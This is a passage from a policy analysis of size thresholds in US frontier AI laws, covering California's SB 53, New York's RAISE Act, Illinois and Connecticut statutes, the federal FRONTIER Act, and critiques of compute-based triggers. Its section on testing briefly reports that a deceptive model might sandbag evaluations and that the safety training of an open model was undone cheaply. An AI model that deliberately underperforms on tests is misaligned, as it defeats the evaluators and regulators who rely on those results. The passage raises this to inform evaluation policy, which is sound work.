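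Using the previous year's revenue creates a different problem when companies grow quickly. A developer with sales of $300 million in 2026 and $3 billion in 2027 would stay in the lower tier until the end of 2027, even if millions of people used its models by then. The delay gives the company time to prepare, but it also postpones the safety framework during the year when the company's influence grows fastest.

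### Laboratories with money but few sales

The most serious objection is that the lower tier includes laboratories with plenty of investors' money but little revenue. *More on SB 53* observed that a model trained with more than 10^26 operations is no safer because a lean startup trained it.

Three trade groups, the California Chamber of Commerce, the Computer & Communications Industry Association and TechNet, made a similar argument to the legislature. They wrote that SB 53 should focus on "model risk, not developer size", and quoted the California Report's warning about developer-level thresholds. Like that report, they used DeepSeek as their example. DeepSeek is a better argument against the compute threshold than against the revenue test, because it became famous for training capable models with comparatively little compute. Such a model would probably fall below the 10^26 threshold, and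 its developer would then have no duties regardless of its revenue.

Anthropic supported the bill and defended the lighter treatment in its letter, writing that smaller companies are less likely to develop powerful models and should not bear unnecessary burdens. The first point is true of small companies in general but not of those in the lower tier, which have all trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations.

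At the September hearing, the committee's vice chair, Diane Dixon, worried that dangerous actors with revenue below $500 million would be "under the radar". Wiener answered that lawmakers could put more obligations on startups, but that startups lack the resources of Google, Meta or OpenAI. He said startups would still have some duties. The chair, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, added that whistleblowers could alert the state to dangers a company did not disclose. The committee approved the bill 12 to 1.

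Wiener's point about resources is persuasive for ordinary startups, but few of them can train a frontier model. If the upper-tier duties occupied five employees, each costing $400,000 a year, the total would be $2 million a year, or 2 percent of the cost of a $100 million training run. A laboratory that can raise $100 million can probably raise another $2 million, which was the reasoning behind SB 1047's cost test. The exemption makes more sense as protection for future entrants, if computing becomes cheap enough for a company with modest funding to pass 10^26 operations.

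A test based on spending could cover the well-funded laboratory before it had sold anything. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording would do so if the laboratory spent more than $1 billion a year on developing advanced general-purpose models.

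## New York's switch from cost to revenue, and Illinois's adoption of the same test

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, sponsored by State Senator Andrew Gounardes and Assembly Member Alex Bores, in June 2025. The bill assigned duties according to how much a company had spent on computing, regardless of its revenue. Governor Hochul signed it in December only after legislators agreed to replace the cost test with California's revenue test. Illinois and Connecticut adopted the revenue test in 2026.

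### The cost test and the $5 million figure

The first version of the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025), dated 27 March, took its figures from SB 1047. It defined a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations at a compute cost above $100 million, or any model distilled from such a model. The bill's main duties applied to "large developers", companies that had trained at least one frontier model costing more than $5 million and had spent more than $100 million in total on training frontier models.

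The $5 million figure mattered only for distilled models. A model trained from scratch had to cost more than $100 million to count as a frontier model, so its developer automatically met both spending tests.

The New York State Senate moved the $5 million threshold into the definition of a frontier model in the revised version that both houses passed on 12 June. A distilled model now counted only if its own compute cost exceeded $5 million, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* also explains. Cooley compares the amended law with an "original" that includes an annual audit, whistleblower protections and the $5 million in the developer test, but those provisions come from earlier drafts, and legislators had removed or moved them before the vote.

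| Text | Frontier model | Company with the main duties |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025, as introduced | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million, or any model distilled from one | Has trained a frontier model costing over $5 million and spent over $100 million on frontier models in total |
| June 2025, as passed | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million, or a model distilled from one for over $5 million | Has trained a frontier model and spent over $100 million on frontier models in total |
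| March 2026, as amended | Over 10^26 operations | Has trained or begun training a frontier model and has revenue over $500 million |

Moving the figure exempted some companies that made many cheap models. Suppose a laboratory distils one model for $6 million and 25 others for $4 million each. Under the March text, all 26 are frontier models, their total cost is $106 million, and the laboratory is a large developer. Under the June text, only the $6 million model counts, so the laboratory is not a large developer. The June text also limited compute cost to the final training run, which excluded failed runs and experiments.

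The March version also based fines on compute cost, with maximums of 5 percent of a developer's total for a first violation and 15 percent for later ones. Developers had to report that total to the Attorney General every year. In its next draft, the New York State Senate replaced the percentages with fixed maximums of $10 million and $30 million and dropped the report. These limits were higher than the percentage limits for a developer that had spent $100 million on compute and lower for one that had spent more than $200 million. Without the annual report, the state would have had no routine way to learn which developers had crossed the cost threshold.

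### Why the bill covered distilled models

In testimony for the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) described distillation as prompting one model for outputs that can be used to train another. The RAISE Act's definition was narrower, covering only supervised learning (training on example answers) that produced a smaller model with "similar or equivalent capabilities".

That last condition suggests why the sponsors wanted distillation covered. A distilled model may perform nearly as well as the original, so a criminal could do almost as much harm with it, even though its own training falls far below a compute or cost threshold. *SB 1047* had no rule for this case, and *NY State has a new frontier model bill quick takes* called the coverage of distillation the biggest difference from similar earlier bills.

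Distillation attracted more attention after the bill passed. Toner says that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all reported in the months before April 2026 that Chinese companies had distilled their models. In the most detailed report, Anthropic said DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had used more than 24,000 accounts to do so.

The clause would have bound fewer independent distillers than it seems to, because they also had to meet the $100 million total. If a company distilled someone else's frontier model for $20 million, the result would have counted as a frontier model, but the company would have had no duties until its sixth model at that price made it a large developer. The clause mattered more for companies that already qualified through a large model of their own, since they would also have needed a safety protocol for any distilled model that cost more than $5 million.

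It would also have been hard to enforce. The original model had to exceed both 10^26 operations and $100 million in cost, and outsiders often do not know either figure. The bill did not specify how close two models' capabilities had to be to count as similar. Still, it addressed a gap in the European Commission's counting rules.

### Hochul's rewrite

New York governors can sign a bill on condition that the legislature then passes an agreed set of changes, called a chapter amendment. Governor Hochul has used this practice actively (Berman and Oberfield, *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, 2025). Her opening offer on the RAISE Act was a complete rewrite that copied SB 53 almost word for word, according to City & State's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs, but lawmakers still got some wins* (2025).

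The sponsors recovered several of the duties. Developers would have 72 hours to report a safety incident instead of California's 15 days, large developers would have to describe their safety measures "in detail", and a new office in the Department of Financial Services would supervise them. They did not recover the cost test, the distillation clause or the ban on releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm.

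Hochul complained in her approval message that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". She was objecting to how the legislature had written the duties, and the passage that Berman and Oberfield quote gives no reason for preferring revenue to cost. Uniformity with California is a more likely reason for the switch, since lobbyists had argued for it and Hochul praised it at the signing.

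Governor Hochul signed the original bill on 19 December 2025. The second chamber passed the amendment on 11 March 2026 and Hochul signed it on 27 March, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The original was due to take effect on 19 March, 90 days after she signed it, so the cost test appears to have been in effect for about a week before the amendment postponed the whole act to January 2027.

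### Who left and who came in

The amendment did more than exempt companies. The table compares the June 2025 text with the amended law for five invented developers.

| Developer | June 2025 text | Amended law |
|---|---|---|
| Trained a model with 2 × 10^26 operations for $200 million; revenue $30 million | Main duties | Lighter tier |
| Trained the same model; revenue $2 billion | Main duties | Main duties |
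| Trained a model with 1.2 × 10^26 operations for $90 million; revenue $30 million | None | Lighter tier |
| Trained the same $90 million model; revenue $2 billion | None | Main duties |
| Spent $120 million distilling six models from other companies' frontier models, none above 10^26 operations; revenue $2 billion | Main duties | None |

Of the laboratories still covered, the one with $30 million in revenue and a $200 million model gained the most. It doesn't need a safety framework, and it faces no civil penalty for failing to file reports or for making false statements. Under the June text, a first violation could have cost it $10 million.

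City & State points out that the cost test would also have covered companies in countries such as China, where revenues are generally lower. This is a fair point about independent Chinese laboratories, but not about Alibaba, whose group revenue is far above $500 million.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the change as narrowing the group with additional obligations. That is true for developers with low revenue, but a high-revenue company that trains an inexpensive model above 10^26 operations had none of the duties under the June text and now has all of them. The number of such companies should grow as computing gets cheaper, whereas the cost test would have released more companies each year.

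The amended definition also includes anyone who has started training a frontier model. The June text applied to a company that "has trained" one, so a newcomer had no duties during its first training run.

Two smaller changes concern universities and buyers of models. The June text exempted academic research at any accredited university, but the amendment, S8828 (New York State Senate, 2026), limited the exemption to institutions in New York State and added Empire AI, a public-private research partnership. A university in Boston that trained a frontier model and offered it in New York would therefore be a frontier developer, though few universities could afford to train one. The June text also transferred a developer's duties to anyone who bought full rights to its model, but the amended law does not. If a small laboratory sells its model to a company with $10 billion in revenue that has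 never trained one, the buyer does not appear to become a frontier developer.

### The $100 million condition is gone

Lawyers have given conflicting accounts of the amended definition. An article in the National Law Review says a frontier model must still have cost more than $100 million in compute, in addition to exceeding 10^26 operations. Cooley says the amendment removed both the cost condition and the distillation clause.

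Cooley is right. S8828 repeals the entire original article and replaces it with one that defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The definition contains no dollar figure, and the new article does not define compute cost. The National Law Review piece described the amendments as still to come, and it seems to have combined the agreed revenue threshold with the old definition of a frontier model. A company relying on that piece could wrongly conclude that it had no duties in New York for a $90 million model trained with more than 10^26 operations.

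### Illinois adds audits

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315), which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026, uses the same thresholds as New York: 10^26 operations and $500 million in revenue, including affiliates' revenue. Legislators had an alternative in SB 3444, whose definition included a $100 million cost test and no revenue test.

The main addition is that a large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. For example, if a frontier developer's revenue first passes $500 million in 2028, it becomes a large frontier developer on 1 January 2029, because the test uses the previous year's revenue, and its audit duty begins on 1 April 2029.

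The auditor needs experience working with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee may not depend on the result. The developer must give the auditor unredacted versions of what it has published, but can insist that the auditor read them at the developer's premises and take no notes. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy. If it fails to have an audit, it faces a penalty of up to $1 million the first time and $3 million after that.

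Much of Illinois's audit requirement comes from the abandoned March 2025 draft of New York's RAISE Act, which also required an annual independent audit with a 90-day grace period and an assessment of the developer's internal controls, in nearly the same words. Illinois thus combined California's coverage with an audit that New York's legislators had dropped before their own bill passed. The amended RAISE Act requires no audit, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms, although Dougherty's *Pritzker signs landmark AI regulation bill that aims to mitigate risks* (2026) reports that New York requires a single audit.

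Critics disagree about how much judgment auditors will have to use. Ninia Linero of TechNet, an industry group, told legislators that auditors would have to make "highly subjective determinations" without national standards, Dougherty reports. Scott Wisor of Secure AI, an advocacy group that helped shape the bill, was concerned that a company could pass with a framework that leaves its model dangerous, since an auditor checks whether the developer follows its own framework. Wisor's description fits most of the audit, which concerns compliance with published commitments. Linero's objection is stronger for the assessment of internal controls, because the Act does not define adequate controls.

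The audit makes crossing $500 million in revenue more expensive in Illinois than in California. Large developers must also file a yearly disclosure statement and share the cost of administering the Act, which frontier developers below the revenue threshold don't have to do.

The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026), but the audits and the duty to publish a safety framework start a year later. The delay should matter little to companies that already publish a framework for California.

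### Connecticut's narrower law

Connecticut uses the same thresholds in SB 5, a broad AI law that Governor Ned Lamont signed in 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Connecticut Enacts Sweeping AI Law* (2026) gives them as 10^26 operations for a frontier developer and $500 million in annual gross revenue for a large frontier developer. The developer must also do business in Connecticut.

Connecticut's duties are much lighter than those in the other states. Connecticut does not require safety plans, model evaluations or transparency reports, as Kilpatrick's *Connecticut Enacts New AI Legislation* explains. Since 1 October 2026, frontier developers there may not retaliate against employees who raise concerns about catastrophic risks, and large ones must set up an anonymous reporting channel by January 2027. New York's law lacks such protections because the state dropped its whistleblower section before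 the vote.

SB 5 also uses a threshold based on users rather than size or compute. Its rules on labelling AI-generated images, audio and video apply to certain systems with more than one million monthly users. A user count suits labelling better because the purpose is to help the public recognise synthetic media.

### What a shared definition achieves

Companies mainly wanted predictability. Lobbyists in New York argued that uniform state bills would give the industry certainty, according to Axios' *N.Y. Gov. Kathy Hochul signs sweeping AI safety bill* (2025). Tech:NYC (2025), a trade group, welcomed the alignment with California as a step towards "reducing patchwork policy" for companies that operate across state lines. Hochul likewise spoke of a "unified benchmark" among leading technology states, in a statement quoted in eWeek's *NY Governor Seeks AI Safety Via RAISE Act Signing* (2025).

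Supporters in Illinois presented the shared approach as a substitute for federal law. Dougherty reports that lawmakers there estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market. Caitlin Niedermeyer of OpenAI told a Senate committee that aligned state frameworks could create a "de facto national direction of travel", although the company still preferred federal rules.

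A developer can add up its training compute and revenue once and know its tier in all three states, but it still has to track different duties. Illinois adopted New York's deadline for incident reports rather than California's longer one, and the disclosure statement is due every two years in New York but every year in Illinois. Following the stricter deadline everywhere solves part of this problem. Cooley considers a common compliance programme feasible for California and New York as long as companies account for the differences.

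The definitions also differ slightly for companies that modify someone else's model. New York copied the California wording that probably excludes a bank adapting a licensed model. Illinois refers to a person who trains a frontier model "using computing power" above the threshold. The Illinois law probably doesn't cover the bank either, but the bank's textual argument is weaker there because the model's total compute includes the original training run.

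The sponsors treated the shared definition as a base to which they could add duties. Bores said the New York deal had proved that SB 53 was "not the ceiling on AI safety", and the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025) lists the faster incident reports, higher fines for repeat violations and new office as gains over California. Illinois then added the audit. Neither state lowered the revenue threshold or restored coverage of distilled models, so a developer that distills a model and keeps its own training below 10^26 operations has no duties under any of these frontier rules, however capable the model is.

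## The case for a development-spending test, and the federal bills of 2026

Under the state laws, a laboratory can raise billions of dollars, train a frontier model and stay in the lighter tier because it has few customers. A law that counts spending on AI development can move that laboratory into the heavier tier much sooner. The FRONTIER Act, introduced on 23 July 2026, is the first of these measures to count development spending. Its lead sponsors are Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. Seven weeks earlier they had published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that measured size by revenue alone.

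### Why count development spending

A spending test reaches well-funded laboratories early, and it also spares large companies that do little AI development. A supermarket chain that trains one frontier model as an experiment stays in the lower tier, whatever its sales, until it spends about as much on AI as a serious developer. Spending is also better evidence than sales that a company can afford to comply.

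A broad spending test is harder to avoid than a narrow cost test. New York's 2025 bill counted only the computing used in final training runs. The U.S. House of Representatives text of the FRONTIER Act counts whatever a company pays for AI "development, training, fine-tuning, modification, security, or evaluation", which includes salaries, failed runs and experiments. A company can lower that total only by doing less AI work, which would put it behind its competitors.

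AI development spending is hard to measure because companies don't report it as a standard line in their accounts. The bill solves part of this problem by counting costs regardless of how a company books them. Suppose a laboratory buys $900 million of chips, uses them only for training, and pays its staff $200 million over the next three years. If it writes the chips off over five years, its accounts show $740 million of costs for those three years, but the total under the bill is $1.1 billion. The bill doesn't specify how to divide the cost of chips that train models on some days and serve customers on others.

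Two features of the definition work against its purpose. Spending on security and evaluation counts, so a laboratory just under the threshold could cross it by testing its models more thoroughly. Spending on AI of every kind also counts, including on systems far simpler than frontier models. A carmaker that spends $1 billion on self-driving software and then trains one frontier model is a large frontier developer, even though it has done little frontier development.

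### What changed between June and July

The June draft had a revenue floor even for its basic tier. A company that trained a frontier model would have counted as a frontier developer only if it and its affiliates had more than $50 million in revenue in the previous calendar year, according to ArentFox Schiff's *House GAAIA Discussion Draft Proposes Federal AI Governance Framework*. The state laws have no such floor, as Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* notes. A laboratory with no sales would have had no duties under the draft, however much it spent.

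| | Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | FRONTIER Act, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Over 10^26 operations, and revenue over $50 million in the previous calendar year | Over 10^26 operations |
| Large frontier developer | Revenue over $500 million in the previous calendar year | Over 36 months, revenue over $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion |
| Very large frontier developer | No such tier | Over 36 months, revenue over $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion |
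| Who needs a government-licensed assessor | Large developers | Very large developers |
| Normal deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours |
| State laws displaced | Those "specifically regulating" AI model development, for three years | Those on transparency, audits and incident reports for catastrophic risk, with no end date |

The $50 million figure is one year's revenue in the draft but a three-year total in the bill, which averages less than $17 million a year. The bill's $1 billion of spending is also a three-year total. It averages $333 million a year, a third of the rate in Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample wording.

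Under the bill, the totals are also checked on the first day of every month, so it would cover a fast-growing company within weeks, while the state laws would not cover that company until the next calendar year.

Laboratories with modest sales and at least $1 billion of AI spending moved into the large tier, and those with almost no sales became subject to the basic duties. Companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue but less than $1 billion of AI spending dropped out of the large tier. Many companies that stayed in the tier no longer needed a licensed assessor.

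The sponsors have said little about why they made the change. One of them, Scott Franklin, came closest to giving a reason in Rep. Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), where he said that tying coverage to "substantial AI research and development investments" lets smaller innovators avoid unnecessary red tape. That explains why a bill might count spending, but a $500 million revenue test spares small companies too. Scott Peters, another sponsor, credited researchers, experts and civil society advocates with improving the draft but didn't mention the thresholds. Neither statement explains the choice of $1 billion or $10 billion.

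The bill's definition of an affiliate probably contains a drafting error. It covers companies linked by control "through an intermediary" and does not mention direct control. Under a literal reading, a laboratory's revenue and spending would include those of a corporation that owned it through a holding company, but not those of a corporation that owned it outright.

### What each tier must do

Frontier developers of any size must report safety incidents to the Commerce Department, and within 24 hours to law enforcement if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Developers that violate this duty, or the duty to publish a report with each new model, face penalties of up to $1 million a day. Enforcement against smaller frontier developers is therefore much stricter than in California, where they face no civil penalty.

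Besides having a safety framework and a yearly audit, large developers must report to the government, normally every three months, on the risks of using their models internally. They must also register, name their major owners and pay fees. A company has at least 90 days after it first qualifies to comply with most of these duties.

Very large developers must hire a licensed independent verification organisation to judge whether their precautions are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risk. The organisation must report at least every six months, and if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, it must refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours.

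The government's strongest power applies to companies of any size. The Secretary may suspend the development, release or internal use of any frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days. A final order lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it after a new finding. An order normally also covers modified versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs, which partly restores the concern with distillation that New York dropped. But it binds only the developer, related companies and anyone who knowingly acts with them, so it would not stop an unconnected company that had distilled the model.

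### Three firms under the state and federal tests

Three hypothetical firms have each trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Tern has annual revenue of $200 million and has spent $2 billion on AI development over three years. Heron has annual revenue of $600 million and has spent $300 million. Osprey has no revenue and has spent $3 billion.

| Firm | California, New York and Illinois | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
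|---|---|---|---|
| Tern | Lower tier | Lower tier | Large |
| Heron | Large | Large | Lower tier |
| Osprey | Lower tier | No duties | Lower tier |

Tern is now covered and Heron no longer is, as supporters of a spending test argue should happen. Tern's revenue over 36 months is $600 million, far above the $50 million floor, and it has spent twice the required $1 billion. Heron has three-year revenue of $1.8 billion but has spent less than a third of the required amount.

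Osprey best illustrates the argument for counting spending, but the bill leaves it in the lower tier, where it would need no safety framework or audit. A firm must meet both the spending and revenue conditions to be in the upper tier. Osprey has spent three times the required amount but fails the revenue condition.

The gap closes soon after Osprey starts selling. At $5 million a month, its revenue would pass $50 million in the eleventh month, and it would become a large developer on the first day of the twelfth. Under the state laws, yearly sales of $60 million would leave it in the lower tier. A laboratory that built very capable models for years without selling anything would stay in the lower federal tier. The revenue floor may spare research organisations that sell nothing, but it is hard to justify on safety grounds, because the bill itself treats a developer's internal use of its models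 as a possible source of catastrophe.

### Federal duties in exchange for preemption

Both texts would impose federal duties on frontier developers and, in exchange, take away some of the states' power to impose their own. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes the June draft as a real compromise. Obernolte had supported a 2025 moratorium on state AI laws that would have put almost nothing in their place, while Trahan had favoured more oversight. The Senate removed that moratorium from a budget bill by 99 votes to 1 (Future of Privacy Forum).

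The White House argues that states should not regulate AI development because it is "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Bullock's case for a federal law rests more on what each level of government is able to do. California cannot make a company publish more than a cursory safety framework, and Bullock names Elon Musk's xAI as one that has published just that. The Commerce Department could set minimum standards and license auditors, who might otherwise compete to be lenient with the companies that pay them.

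That last argument is weaker for the July bill, which requires licensed assessors only in the top tier, whereas the draft required them for every large developer. Large developers below that tier choose an unlicensed auditor under rules much like those in Illinois, and Bullock expected Illinois's audits to deteriorate for this reason.

Even so, Bullock judged that the draft as written would do more harm than good because it preempted too much state law. It would have displaced any state law "specifically regulating" the development of an AI model, a phrase no earlier preemption statute had used. Bullock expected courts to look at a law's effect as well as its wording. In *National Meat Association v. Harris*, the Supreme Court struck down a California ban on selling certain meat because it worked as a command to slaughterhouses, which only the federal government could regulate. By the same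 reasoning, a state rule about chatbots might fail if companies could comply only by training their models differently.

Bullock thought the draft would almost certainly displace a Texas law against building AI systems to produce child sexual abuse material and California's training-data disclosure law, AB 2013. Bullock thought blocking laws that states had not yet passed would be a greater loss. State legislatures have acted on AI much more readily than Congress, so a modest federal law might remain the only one while models became more dangerous.

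Others objected to the trade itself. The Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, was an early critic. Its chief executive, Steinhauser, said in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) that a national standard "should protect at least as much as it preempts" and that the draft did not. On the right, Representative Chip Roy of Texas called preemption a "non-starter", according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*.

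Bullock's suggested remedy was to displace state rules only on the subjects the federal law covers. The July bill largely does this. It limits preemption to transparency, outside audits and incident reporting for catastrophic risk, and expressly preserves state laws that protect minors. Rep. Lori Trahan's office says the preemption clause is aimed at state frontier-safety statutes such as those of California, New York and Illinois. Most of the other laws on Bullock's list would probably survive.

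The preemption now covers fewer subjects than in the draft, but it no longer has a three-year limit. It also applies to more companies than the federal duties do, because the bill stops states from creating new obligations on these subjects for anyone who builds, trains or owns an AI model, including developers below 10^26 operations. California's legislature left the risks from smaller companies' models to later legislation. Under the FRONTIER Act, California could not require those companies to publish a safety framework, and federal law would not require it either. The federal official in charge could raise the thresholds but not lower them, so only a new act of Congress could narrow this gap.

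Under the July bill, Heron, which states already cover, would lose its state duty to publish a safety framework and gain no federal one. Steinhauser's standard is that a federal law should protect at least as much as it preempts. The bill therefore meets that standard for Tern but not for Heron.

The clause is also ambiguous because it bars states from enforcing laws that impose "new" substantive obligations but doesn't say what they must be newer than. The sponsors plainly mean to displace existing state laws, but a state could argue that obligations already in force when Congress acted are not new.

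### The executive order, and where the measures stand

President Trump signed an executive order on AI on 2 June 2026, two days before the sponsors released their draft. As Bullock describes, it set up a voluntary programme, led by the National Security Agency (NSA), to test frontier models for offensive hacking ability before release. The order reportedly leaves the NSA's director to define "frontier model". The director can therefore base the definition directly on capabilities and cover a cheap model that is unusually good at hacking. A company could not then predict from its compute or its accounts whether its model would be covered, but that matters less in a voluntary programme than it would in a law with fines.

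Ten days later the administration went beyond voluntary testing and used export controls to bar foreign nationals from Anthropic's Fable 5 model, which in practice forced the company to withdraw it from the public. No coverage threshold governed that decision. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk only through the Act's emergency orders.

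The executive order is the only one of the three measures to have taken effect. The Great American AI Act is still a discussion draft, and the FRONTIER Act is still before House committees. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by 17 September (Saxena, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, 2026). On 16 September, Rep. Lori Trahan's *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately* (2026) announced an appeal to House leaders. If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

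## The case against size tests

Compute, training cost, revenue and spending all measure the size of a model or its developer, and some critics think lawmakers should use none of them. Some of these critics want a law's duties to depend on what a model can do, while others want to regulate the use of AI but not its development. Governor Newsom drew on both arguments when he vetoed California's SB 1047 on 29 September 2024.

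### Newsom's two objections

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, asked whether a threshold should depend on "the cost and number of computations" or on a system's actual risks. He warned that smaller, specialised models might be at least as dangerous as the ones the bill covered, so a law limited to the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security". He also objected that the bill ignored whether a system operated in a high-risk setting or involved critical decisions or sensitive data, so a large model would face strict standards even when it performed only basic functions.

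The objection that small models may be dangerous would mean that SB 1047 should have covered more models, while the objection that large models mostly do harmless work would mean it should have covered fewer. Neither is a reason to exempt the largest models, and Newsom agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting. But he proposed no other threshold, and a year later he signed SB 53, which also relies on compute and revenue but imposes lighter duties.

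His point about specialised models is strongest in biology. Heim and Koessler note that AI tools for narrow biological tasks, such as predicting protein structure, generally take about a hundredth as much compute to train as general-purpose models. Executive Order 14110 therefore had a lower threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, as Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn point out in *Beyond FLOPs*. SB 53 would not cover a narrow biological tool of any size, because it applies only to models trained on broad data and designed for general output.

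A lower threshold may not solve the problem either. Heim and Koessler doubt that compute predicts the abilities of biological tools well, since data quality matters much more for these tools. A threshold of 10^23 operations would also cover many university laboratories, because that much computing costs only about $70,000 at the price Heim and Koessler use.

### Compute as a stand-in for risk

The main academic critique, *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (Hooker, 2024), came two months before the veto. Hooker argued that no government had justified choosing 10^25 or 10^26 over any other number. Larger models produce more toxic text and leak more memorised data, but these problems already appear far below either threshold. As data and training methods improve, a fixed threshold also stops matching the abilities lawmakers had in mind.

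Some of Hooker's evidence is about parameter counts rather than compute. Hooker points out that Aya 23, with 8 billion parameters, easily outperforms BLOOM, which has 176 billion. This shows that parameter counts are a poor guide to capability, but small models often train on much more text, which takes more compute. By the usual formula, a model with 8 billion parameters takes as much compute to train as one with 176 billion if it trains on 22 times as many tokens.

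Bommasani and colleagues add that risk also depends on how developers distribute a model and how widely people adopt it, which better measurement of compute would not capture.

Hooker would replace the fixed number with a ranking. Regulators would score each year's models on an index of several measures, including tests for the specific dangers that worry them, and examine the top 5 to 10 percent. The EU similarly sets its poverty line at 60 percent of median income, so the line moves as incomes change. With a ranking, regulators would always have some models to examine, including ones already in use.

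But a developer could not know its rank until its competitors had released their models. The number of models under scrutiny would also depend on how many weak ones other people released. If the rule covered the top 5 percent, an increase from 200 models to 2,000 would raise the number covered from 10 to 100, even if all the additional models were trivial.

### What a capability trigger would look like

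A law based on capability has to name the dangerous abilities, specify how to test for them and set a score at which duties begin. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists the abilities that evaluators usually look for: helping with biological, chemical and cyber attacks, persuading people, and spreading or replicating without human help.

A hypothetical statute could cover any model that helps untrained people complete at least twice as many steps of a difficult laboratory procedure as a similar group using only a search engine. The developer would recruit both groups and compare their results. If the search group averaged 4 steps out of 20, the law would apply when the model group averaged 8 or more. This rule could cover a small biological model and exempt an enormous one that gave no useful help. But when the model group's average is close to 8, whether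 the law applies may depend on whom the developer recruited and how well the participants wrote their prompts.

AI companies already write rules for themselves based on what their models can do. OpenAI's safety framework tracks an ability if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, and sets a "high" threshold where the ability significantly increases an existing risk. A legislature could borrow this structure, but it would need its own evidence for the thresholds. An internal OpenAI group approves the analysis behind them, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave the company only 25 percent for outside validation of that work.

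The Center for Data Innovation's *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) asks Congress to leave the details of the definition out of the statute and direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal body, to write a capability-based one in consultation with companies and update it regularly. The EU can already use benchmarks to designate models below its compute threshold, and SB 1047 had a "similar capability" clause until its sponsor removed it.

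### Problems with testing

The Chamber of Commerce complained about SB 1047 that nobody can test a model before it exists. The same complaint applies to any rule triggered by a model's capabilities. Heim and Koessler consider capability forecasts highly unreliable, so under such a rule a developer could not know in advance whether the law would apply.

Companies can also dispute the results. Small changes to a prompt can greatly change a model's answers, and failing to find an ability does not prove that the model lacks it. Heim and Koessler warn that a developer could choose favourable tests or design a model to do badly on them, and that a deceptive model might deliberately underperform, which researchers call sandbagging. A model that refuses dangerous requests may look harmless when it is not. Toh and Jain cite researchers who undid the safety training of Llama 2-Chat 70B, an open model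 from Meta, for less than $200. A serious test therefore has to include versions of the model that testers have fine-tuned to bring out its full abilities.

Evaluations cover only the dangers that someone thought to test for, which is why *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) rejects them as the primary threshold. There are also few people to run them. Brundage and colleagues estimate that specialised organisations have only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI safety evaluations. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that compute and cost may be "the only tenable proxy available" until governments can evaluate models well themselves. It defends them mainly for procedural duties such as registration, where a mistake does little harm, and accepts that restrictions on releasing models need more careful analysis.

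Even some critics of compute thresholds want a clear number. The lawyers Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn argue that a qualitative test with several parts would create too much uncertainty and discourage innovation. The Institute for Law & AI's *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance* suggests that a compute figure could clarify policies that refer broadly to "systems with dangerous capabilities".

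These are good reasons not to use capability to decide who has to start testing, but weaker reasons not to use it for heavier duties later, once evaluators have had time to examine the model.

### Regulating uses instead

The second camp thinks a model has no fixed level of danger to measure. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who also runs an investment firm, argued during the fight over SB 1047 that safety is a property of applications. An electric motor, for example, can go into a blender, a dialysis machine or a guided bomb, and its manufacturer cannot guarantee what buyers will build. The venture capital firm a16z has also urged lawmakers to regulate harmful uses of AI rather than its development.

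Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, gave a more detailed version of the argument in *AI Safety Is Not a Model Property* (2024). They argued that a request for a persuasive email looks the same whether the sender is planning a marketing campaign or a fraud. The developer alone therefore cannot make the model safe, and much of the defence has to come from elsewhere, such as email filters that detect malicious links.

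A use-based law places duties on the people who know the context in which a system is used. Colorado's 2024 law, SB 24-205, defined a high-risk system as one that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a consequential decision in fields such as employment, lending, housing or healthcare. Such laws are not necessarily easier on business. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn report that Virginia's governor vetoed a similar bill over its effect on economic growth.

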